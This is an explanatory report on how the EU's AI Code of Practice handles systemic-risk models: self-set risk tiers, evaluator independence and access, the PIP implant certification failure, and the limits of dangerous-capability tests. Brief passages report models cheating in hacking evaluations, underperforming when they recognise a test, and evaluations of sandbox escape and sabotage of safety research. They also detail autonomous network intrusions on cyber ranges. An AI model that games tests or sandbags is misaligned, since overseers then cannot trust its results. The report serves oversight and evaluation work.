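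The company submits the results to the AI Office in a *Model Report* by the day of release. The report has to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the model may be public for three weeks before officials see the full evidence. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and reports serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the harm.

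A provider can skip the outside evaluators and the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, if quick benchmarks and the model's known characteristics show no material increase in risk. This makes sense for minor variants, but the earlier model can be one that was on sale before the Code existed and never went through the full process, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

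### How a company sets its own limit

For the four specified risks, the acceptance criteria must be *tiers*, which are levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The Code gives no tiers, so the following ones for cyber offence are invented. In this example, the company tests what its model can do without human help on simulated computer networks.

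| Tier | The model reaches it by | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaking into half of the small, undefended networks | Training to refuse, monitoring for abuse |
| 2 | breaking into half of the defended corporate networks | Filters on requests and answers, full access for vetted users only |
| 3 | breaking into half of the industrial control networks | No release until the company has developed stronger safeguards |

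Suppose the model breaks into every undefended network, 44 per cent of the corporate ones and none of the industrial ones. That is below the 50 per cent needed for tier 2, but the Code requires a safety margin because the tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. The company has chosen a margin of ten percentage points, so it treats 40 per cent as enough and places the model in tier 2.

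It adds the filters and hires people to attack them. They get a forbidden answer in 3 per cent of attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.97^n

which is 26 per cent for ten attempts and 95 per cent for a hundred. The company decides to block accounts after a few suspicious requests, rates the remaining risk "moderate", declares this acceptable and releases the model. In its Model Report it notes that the justification would fail if somebody published a reliable way round the filters.

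A second company with an identical model sets tier 2 at 80 per cent with a margin of five points. Its model counts as tier 1 and goes on sale with refusal training and monitoring. Both companies have carried out every step. If either later builds a model that reaches tier 3, it must write a tier 4, because the Code always requires one tier that the model has not reached.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a framework template based mainly on the Code. The template combines example language with placeholders for companies to fill in, and the Code treats the limits in roughly the same way.

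### Who inside the company decides

When a company sets its own limits, a lot depends on who applies them. A head of product whose bonus depends on the release is a poor judge of whether 44 per cent is close enough to 50. Commitment 8 of the Code addresses this by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- *Oversight* goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
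- *Ownership* goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring* goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who has no responsibility for research or products.
- *Assurance* goes to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole arrangement works.

A company that adopts this structure, where appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the measure, but it can organise itself differently if it defines the responsibilities clearly. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's indicators of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

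Companies evidently found this commitment hard to interpret. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of it that the European Commission published in October, concludes that the four roles most need clarification and provides a checklist for them. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Banks divide responsibility in a similar way, with a risk department that is separate from the traders, and auditors who check both. The weakness of this division in AI companies is that the Code gives the risk officer no veto. The chief executive can release a model over the officer's objection, as long as the Model Report describes how the company made the decision.

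### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code as of August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter matters for only a few of them, because most do not make frontier models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

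A company that has not signed the Code must prove its compliance in another way, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, so the Code may still be the reference point for non-signatories.

The leading developers were writing frameworks for themselves before the Code gave these documents a legal role. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' practices with the Code's measures. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions date from April and May 2025, shortly before the Code came out. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar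 comparison. Both comparisons predate enforcement, so they cannot show whether companies have tightened their limits since August 2026.

### Can a company comply and still be dangerous?

The second company in the example completed every step the text of the Code requires, yet it put a capable hacking tool on sale with light safeguards. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which reviews more than 40 regulatory documents, finds that they generally set detailed requirements for how a risk assessment is structured but give too little guidance on how to carry it out.

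The AI Office has legal grounds to object. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the tiers have to be "appropriate", so officials could tell the second company that 80 per cent is too high. But they would have little to measure that figure against. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Where it requires the state of the art, it means something beyond best practice, which is whatever is "accepted amongst providers". The Commission applies a stricter test to harmonised standards, and the Code would fail it on two points. Under the Commission's checklist, the wording should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the requirements should concern the product rather than the maker's competence or resources.

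Companies choose how much risk to accept, but they have to choose beforehand, which is a real advantage over deciding case by case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates this advantage when it says that companies therefore can't relax the limit if a finished model turns out to exceed it. A company may update its framework when it sees fit, including shortly before a release. It then has to record how and why it changed the text and show the new version to the AI Office within five business days. This lets the AI Office see a change made for convenience, but doesn't prevent the company from making it.

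The vagueness begins in the Act. Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI framework, including the Act, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use, and that a statistical tool then check whether a system stays within that rate. The tool gives the system many slightly altered versions of an input and uses the system's confidence scores to estimate how often it would fail.

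The proposal suits its example, an automatic braking system, much better than it suits a frontier model. The tool deals with random disturbances and deliberately excludes malicious attacks, whereas a hacker picks the one request that works. Testing alone also could not demonstrate a failure rate as low as aviation's 10^-9 per hour. After n hours without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so the test would take three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Aviation reaches that rate by also controlling how engineers design and write the software, which is difficult to copy for a model whose abilities emerge from training.

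Defenders of self-set tiers therefore have strong grounds to reply that there is no agreed number to put in the law and that any number tied to today's tests would soon be out of date. A fixed cap on hacking ability would also treat a well-guarded model the same as an unguarded one.

However, the reply works only against a permanent limit. Legislators put a number in the Act for training compute and gave the Commission the power to change it as technology advances. The Code specifies the attacker that a company's security must withstand, including the attacker's budget. The AI Office could likewise publish minimum tiers for the specified risks and revise them every year, while leaving companies free to set stricter ones. It is well placed to see whose limits are loosest, because it receives every signatory's framework unredacted and chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their application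 of the Code coherent.

Minimum tiers might lead companies with stricter limits to loosen them to match the official ones. The tiers would also be easier to write for some risks than for others. Experts can describe a network that a model should not be able to break into unaided, or a step in making a pathogen that it should not explain, but for loss of control they would first have to agree on what to measure.

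## Who checks compliance: developers, notified bodies and outside evaluators

Once a company has set a limit, someone has to check whether its model exceeds it. EU product law assigns such checks to the maker, a private body that the maker pays, or a public authority. For AI models, the three compare roughly as follows.

| Checker | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None, since it profits from the release | Complete | Highest, since its staff built the model |
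| A private body or evaluator | Partial, since it may need the developer's fees or goodwill | Whatever the developer grants | High in a few organisations |
| A public authority | Greatest, though governments also want successful AI companies | Whatever the law lets it demand | Depends on whether it can recruit specialists |

Developers do have an advantage in skill. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report on AI accountability by the US government agency NTIA, judges companies' own evaluations to be more mature than outside ones but still insufficient, because a company that evaluates itself may be more forgiving. It also notes that outside scrutiny has a drawback, because a company that expects to show its findings to others may examine itself less rigorously.

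A notified body that checks a high-risk AI system must be independent of the system's provider and operator, as Marcelin explains. But the provider normally chooses and pays the body, so a body known for strictness may lose customers. The outside evaluators that developers of systemic-risk models bring in under the Code of Practice can face similar pressure. The best-documented failure of a paid checker in EU product law involved breast implants.

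### How PIP's implants passed inspection

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, describes what TÜV certified. In October 1997, TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. After breast implants moved into class III, the highest-risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP submitted its file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later. The file specified a silicone gel made by the American company Nusil.

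By then PIP was filling many of its implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. Criminal investigators traced the practice back to October 2002. According to *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, a report in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach.

TÜV had concentrated on PIP's procedures. A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had never taken an implant off the production line to analyse its contents, had never visited Nusil, and had told PIP's management in advance when it would visit. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before each audit they knew about.

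PIP's purchasing records could have revealed the fraud. The company deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the records but did not falsify the entries for gel from Nusil. Its Nusil purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. At around 300 grams each, those implants would have needed about six tonnes of gel. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department's accounts.

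TÜV replied that comparing purchases with production was complicated because PIP bought many silicone products and an auditor would have had to allow for stocks and cancelled orders. That might excuse missing a small discrepancy, but it hardly excuses missing a year without any purchases.

The fraud came out after PIP's implants began to rupture abnormally often. The French health products agency inspected the company on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. It had sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that 400,000 women were affected, most of them in Latin America. About 30,000 were in France, where more than half had their implants removed. Of those women, 7,500 had suffered a rupture, a leak, inflammation or another problem.

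The public authorities were also slow. According to TÜV, PIP's rupture rate in official figures was in line with other makers' from 2002 to 2007 and rose only in late 2009. Reports of harm therefore did not expose the fraud for about seven years, although an inspector could have found it in 2004 by comparing two sets of records.

An appeal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for offences that included defrauding TÜV. The 2023 ruling contains no finding that TÜV was lenient with PIP to keep its fees. TÜV may have checked only what PIP chose to show it, and changing who pays for the checks would not fix that.

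### When a checker has to look harder

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that TÜV had made only eight visits in ten years, all announced, and had never inspected business records, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*. Every German court that had heard a PIP case against TÜV had rejected it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical-device directive required.

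In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine medical devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court accepted that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients can claim damages from them to national law.

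This rule is weak against concealed fraud because a body that looks only at what the maker presents may never see the evidence that would oblige it to look further.

The French courts got more out of the rule by asking what evidence TÜV's auditors already had in front of them, but it took them a decade to agree:

- **2013:** The Toulon court held TÜV liable. TÜV had to pay the women 5.8 million euros in provisional compensation.
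- **2015:** An appeal court found no fault, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reported that the women would have to repay the money.
- **2018:** The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 judgment and sent the case to a different appeal court, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts.
- **2021:** In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Paris court did so too, but only for the period from September 2006.
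- **2023:** The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability, struck down the Paris court's time limit and sent the remaining questions, including compensation, to an appeal court in Lyon.

In the 2023 ruling, the court agreed that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that should have prompted an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud. By the court's reasoning, TÜV should have noticed the anomaly at its November 2004 audit, more than five years before the French agency's inspection. Two rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced visits (summarised in Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

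Liability therefore gives notified bodies a reason to be careful, but courts can take many years to establish it. The final ruling on TÜV's responsibility came 13 years after the discovery, when thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way.

### Stricter checks and a long queue

EU authorities began to reform the system well before the court cases ended. In 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed to recheck whether each notified body was competent for the devices it assessed. Implementing Regulation 920/2013 introduced joint assessments in 2013, in which experts from the Commission and other member states take part when a national authority vets a notified body. Joint assessments matter because a certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU, so one lenient national authority can weaken the whole system. The same year, the Commission recommended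 that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which began to apply in May 2021, made unannounced visits compulsory, though only once every five years. For class III devices, the notified body must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

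The most visible effect was a fall in the number of notified bodies for medical devices, from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 before the new regulation applied. Those that remained had to be designated again, and only about 20 had completed the process by May 2021. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Hospitals risked losing devices they already used, so in 2023 legislators gave manufacturers of most existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class, to obtain new certificates.

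These figures show that designation became harder to get and certificates took longer to get. They don't show whether notified bodies now catch more fraud, which is difficult to measure because nobody can count undiscovered frauds.

The same bottleneck could appear in AI. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets bodies already designated for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, but the rules for AI in regulated products do not apply until August 2028. By then the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act. The amendment lets them use a single application where the product law already provides for one, which should help.

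### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft of the Code of Practice named the AI Office among the outside testers of systemic-risk models. In the final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the developer appoints the evaluators. The AI Office has a separate legal power to evaluate models itself.

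A signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The only exceptions are for "similarly safe or safer" models and for cases where the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

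That second exception could matter a good deal, because few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum also reports that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. A shortage of AI evaluators would let a model go on sale without an outside check, unlike in medical devices, where a shortage of notified bodies keeps products off the market.

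The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It has no rule on fees, so a developer can presumably pay for an evaluation, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the definition. The developer must also provide adequate computing power and engineering support.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can depend on it, because testing a model before release requires the developer's invitation. The Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who test a model after release and publish what they find. Its rules on testing before release don't include this protection, and not inviting a critical evaluator back may not count as legal or technical retaliation.

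### How much the evaluators get to see

The Code requires "adequate" access, information and time for evaluators. Where appropriate, access can include the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, almost a year before the Commission could enforce the Act's model duties.

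Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a term in the Code's definition of "appropriate":

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be enough | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, with minimal background information | Minor updates, low-risk models | Best practice |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
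| White-box | Examine all internal activity and retrain the model | Step changes in capability | More innovative |

Grey-box access can help evaluators measure dangerous behaviour that is too rare to show up in a small number of tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous correct answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of never seeing it, while an attacker with time and an automated script could ask ten thousand times and would almost certainly get it. An evaluator who knows the answer and can read the model's probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

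If that matching is right, a company could argue that black-box access is enough for any model, because the Code accepts best practice as one form of what is appropriate. The AI Office could fairly point out that the Code also requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and that some of those methods need deeper access.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Researchers have used the probabilities a model returns to infer details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. A version without safeguards would also be dangerous if malicious users obtained it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms, as other industries do. They concede that some more sophisticated tools,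 such as secure enclaves that let evaluators analyse a model without copying it, are still too inefficient or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

The PIP case also shows that the product on sale may not be the one the checker examined. A developer could give evaluators one version of a model and release another, even innocently, because developers often keep adjusting a model until the last moment. A digital fingerprint of the model's parameters would show whether the two versions were identical. This check would be as simple as comparing gel purchases with implants, but the Code does not specifically require it.

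The Code provides for testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. This is the nearest equivalent to an inspector buying a toy in a shop, although the company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it has published.

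The evaluators cannot stop a release, whatever they find. The company decides whether to release the model, and describes in its Model Report whether and how the evaluators' input influenced that decision.

### Where the Commission takes over the assessment

The 2026 amendment gave the Commission a direct role in checking some AI systems before sale. The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment of a high-risk system that it supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

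Suppose a developer builds a face-recognition system for office buildings on its own model and needs an outside assessment. It applies to the Commission, which has to assign the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can dismiss it immediately for poor work. The developer still pays the body directly but is no longer its client, so the body has less reason to please the developer than TÜV had to please PIP.

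This arrangement is better than the usual one, but it will rarely apply. The AI Office does not supervise systems built on a provider's own model if they are related to regulated products, such as medical devices, or are for critical infrastructure. Most systems for police forces, border authorities, banks and courts are also outside its remit. Providers of hiring, education and credit systems assess themselves, so the arrangement will mainly cover some biometric systems. The Commission could widen this category through a delegated act that requires outside assessment for more of the listed uses.

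Even then, the notified body in the example would check only how accurately the system recognises faces and how people oversee it. The underlying model might also be able to break into corporate networks, but the notified body would have no reason to test for that.

### The case for approval before release

A more demanding remedy would require a public body to approve a systemic-risk model before a company releases it, as EU law does for medicines. A drug company submits its trial results to regulators and cannot sell the drug until they authorise it. Medicines agencies also get most of their income from fees paid by the companies they assess, but a company that dislikes one agency's standards cannot simply switch to a more lenient one.

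For AI models, approval would fill two gaps in the Code. Someone other than the developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, and no model could go on sale before the AI Office had received the full evidence. The case for approval is strongest for models that anyone can download, because a company cannot recall the copies.

PIP's history gives this idea only limited support. The French appeal court noted that the US authorities had refused to authorise PIP implants in May 2000, and that nobody had told TÜV. But the refusal came before the date from which investigators could show fraud. A public body reviewing PIP's design file in 2004 would have read about the same Nusil gel as TÜV did. Approval can stop a product whose own file shows it to be unsafe, but inspections are needed to discover that a file is false.

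Approval would also be slow. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. Developers now release new frontier models every few months, so some would be out of date before such a review ended. The delay would also hold back useful models, including those that help defenders find and repair software flaws. The agency would also have no agreed level of acceptable risk for models, whereas a drug regulator can weigh measured benefits against measured side effects. It might approve nearly everything, and its approval would give companies an official defence when something went wrong.

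The United States has moved towards controlling AI models before release without a law that sets out how this should work. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The US government showed that it can act within days, which the EU has not yet done. But without published criteria, developers cannot know in advance what would get a model withdrawn, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is treating competitors alike.

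One possible compromise is a waiting period like the one in EU competition law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait, normally for 25 working days, while it decides whether to clear the deal or investigate further. A similar period for models would delay a developer by about five weeks, close to the time the Code already describes as suitable for an evaluation. The AI Office would need to object only when the evidence was inadequate or the risk clearly too high, so it would not have to certify any model as safe.

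To keep the workload manageable, the waiting period could apply only to models that reach a new risk tier and to systemic-risk models offered for download. The AI Office would have to define the tiers, because a developer that defined its own could avoid the wait by setting the next tier just above its new model's score.

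## Whether the required tests can find dangerous capabilities

Independent checkers and a waiting period would be worth little if the tests missed dangerous capabilities. Testers use capability evaluations to find out what a frontier model could do for a person who tried hard to misuse it, which is a less definite question than whether a toy's wheel fits in a cylinder.

### From a threat to a decision

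Article 55 requires only that tests use standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The Code of Practice adds detail on most of the steps in testing, and a test of hacking ability shows how those steps fit together.

Testers begin with a *threat scenario*, such as a criminal with few skills using a model to break into a company's network and steal its data. The Code requires signatories to develop scenarios for the systemic risks they identify. The testers then build *tasks* that stand in for the scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws that an attacker must exploit one after another. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. The Code lets the provider choose the tasks, but the results must be rigorous enough to be informative about real use.

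Next the testers decide what *tools and effort* to allow. To attack a network, a model needs a way to run commands and a budget of tokens for writing out its reasoning and commands. On The Last Ones, some models could use up to 100 million tokens per run. The Code requires the provider to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenario realistically could. A *human baseline* makes the difficulty easier to judge. Experts would need about 20 hours for the attack in The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. The Code doesn't require a baseline, though it mentions studies of how much a model helps people as one possible method.

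In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Someone then has to compare the score with a *threshold*, which under the Code means the provider's own risk tiers. A model reaches OpenAI's top tier for hacking, Critical, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal. A score on a range can't be compared directly with that definition, because somebody has to judge whether the simulated network is enough like a hardened target.

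The decision may therefore rest on uncertainty about what a model can do. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Under the company's rules, that classification required extra safeguards before release, SecurityWeek reported. The safety margin in the Code should similarly push providers to treat a model that falls just short of a threshold as if it had reached it.

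### Why a low score proves little

Although a successful break-in during a test proves that a model can hack into a network, a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. The AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular found that models succeed at hacking tasks more often when given larger token budgets. The Institute later reported that raising the usual token caps also changes how fast frontier models appear to be improving.

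A company that writes its own risk tiers can therefore end up in a lower one by stopping its agents early, without changing how the tiers are defined. The Code's rule about matching realistic attackers forbids this in principle, but an official would struggle to prove a violation from a single percentage. Asking for scores at several budgets would help. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

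The model can also change during testing. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which became the first to complete both of the institute's ranges. A report on the earlier version, though accurate, would have been out of date. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so someone has to check what a model did as well as whether it succeeded. A model that recognises a test may also score below its actual ability.

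Testers can't try everything, so they often reason from easier tasks to harder ones. If a model can't break into an undefended network, for example, they assume it can't break into a defended one. This requires a reliable ranking of tasks by difficulty, and the rankings are not very reliable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve real software and hardware.

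| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Excluding the Elite challenges, Sol did worst on the Easy ones. The differences for Sol are small enough to be chance, but the AI Security Institute has seen the same pattern in its own tasks, where models struggle with some that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. A model's failure on an easy task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model would fail a harder one.

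### No closed list of uses

Even a perfect test measures only what the testers thought to test for. Engineers can list the situations an automatic braking system will meet because it has a single function, but no one can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, because its users decide what to do with it. The Code therefore asks signatories for some open-ended testing in addition to tests for the risks they have identified.

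Dangerous combinations of capabilities are the hardest to test for. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether coding agents can re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited information, such as a published paper. Developers of such tools sometimes restrict who can use them, and an agent that could rebuild one would make the restriction pointless. Neither a biology quiz nor an ordinary coding test would reveal this ability. The Code lists 13 capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk, which make 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Most of those combinations are surely harmless, but nobody can know which ones without some idea of how an attacker would use them.

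### What the common benchmarks covered in 2025

Much of what developers publish about their models comes from benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with known answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well commonly used benchmarks matched the Code. It examined which of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do, such as inventing facts) each benchmark question tests.

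The study covered five of the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, according to their public documents, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together they contained 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, and three language models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with agreement of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini then labelled the whole collection. A question could count under several headings.

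| What the questions test | Number |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
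| Automated AI research | 0 |

The large numbers overstate how much is tested. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 115,700 of the total, but the test that developers report scores on has only 14,042. Nearly all the rest is practice material from other datasets. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual ones, because any wrong answer counts as a hallucination under the method. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the headings under the Code's four specified risks, harmful manipulation had 88 per cent coverage, but almost all of that is hallucination and bias. Loss of control had 844 questions, but only 31 concern anything other than misalignment with human values, and the other 813 mostly test whether a model knows ethical theory.

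However, the zeros may overstate the gap, because Prandi and colleagues excluded some relevant tests. They left out coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, and they left out SecureBio's biology test even though their own survey found it in the documents of OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the AI Security Institute had also published RepliBench, which measures whether a model can copy itself. So Prandi and colleagues go too far when they write that no established methods exist for detecting such abilities. Their more careful conclusion, that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own, is well supported. A provider that reported only scores from these six benchmarks in its Model Report would have told the AI Office almost nothing about three of the four specified risks.

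### Since then

Specialised tests have multiplied. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can break out of its closed environment, and in April it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) still use MMLU to test knowledge, but they assess agents on their whole course of action and map the results to EU requirements. They would also discard a benchmark result when there is strong evidence that the model saw the questions in training. They have not yet tested the framework in practice.

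A newer problem is that good tests become less informative as models improve. Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a hacking benchmark, according to the Frontier Model Forum. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on another, ExploitBench. A perfect score shows the minimum a model can do, but not whether it could pass a much harder test.

### The hardest range in Britain

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is the best evidence so far that public evaluators can find a dangerous capability. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier simulated networks, the builders did not plant a weak route for the model to find.

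Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

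Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a capability. If the true success rate were below 78 per cent, that result would happen less than one time in twenty. Twelve failures would have been much weaker evidence that the model lacked the capability, because a model that succeeds one time in five still has about a 7 per cent chance of failing twelve times in a row. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

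The conditions matter for what the result means. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials.
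- The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate ones.

So the test doesn't show whether the models could get in from outside or avoid a vigilant defender, or what a member of the public could do with the version on sale. Testing without safeguards was still the right choice, because safeguards can fail and a regulator has to know what the models can do without them. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The result is also relevant to the Code's requirement to match a realistic attacker's effort, since almost any criminal can afford $168.

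OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards about a week after the institute's tests of 10 to 13 November. The institute therefore confirmed a danger that the developer had declared. It hasn't yet shown that it would catch one that a developer had missed or played down, although a range like this would presumably work just as well on a reluctant developer's model if the institute had access to it.

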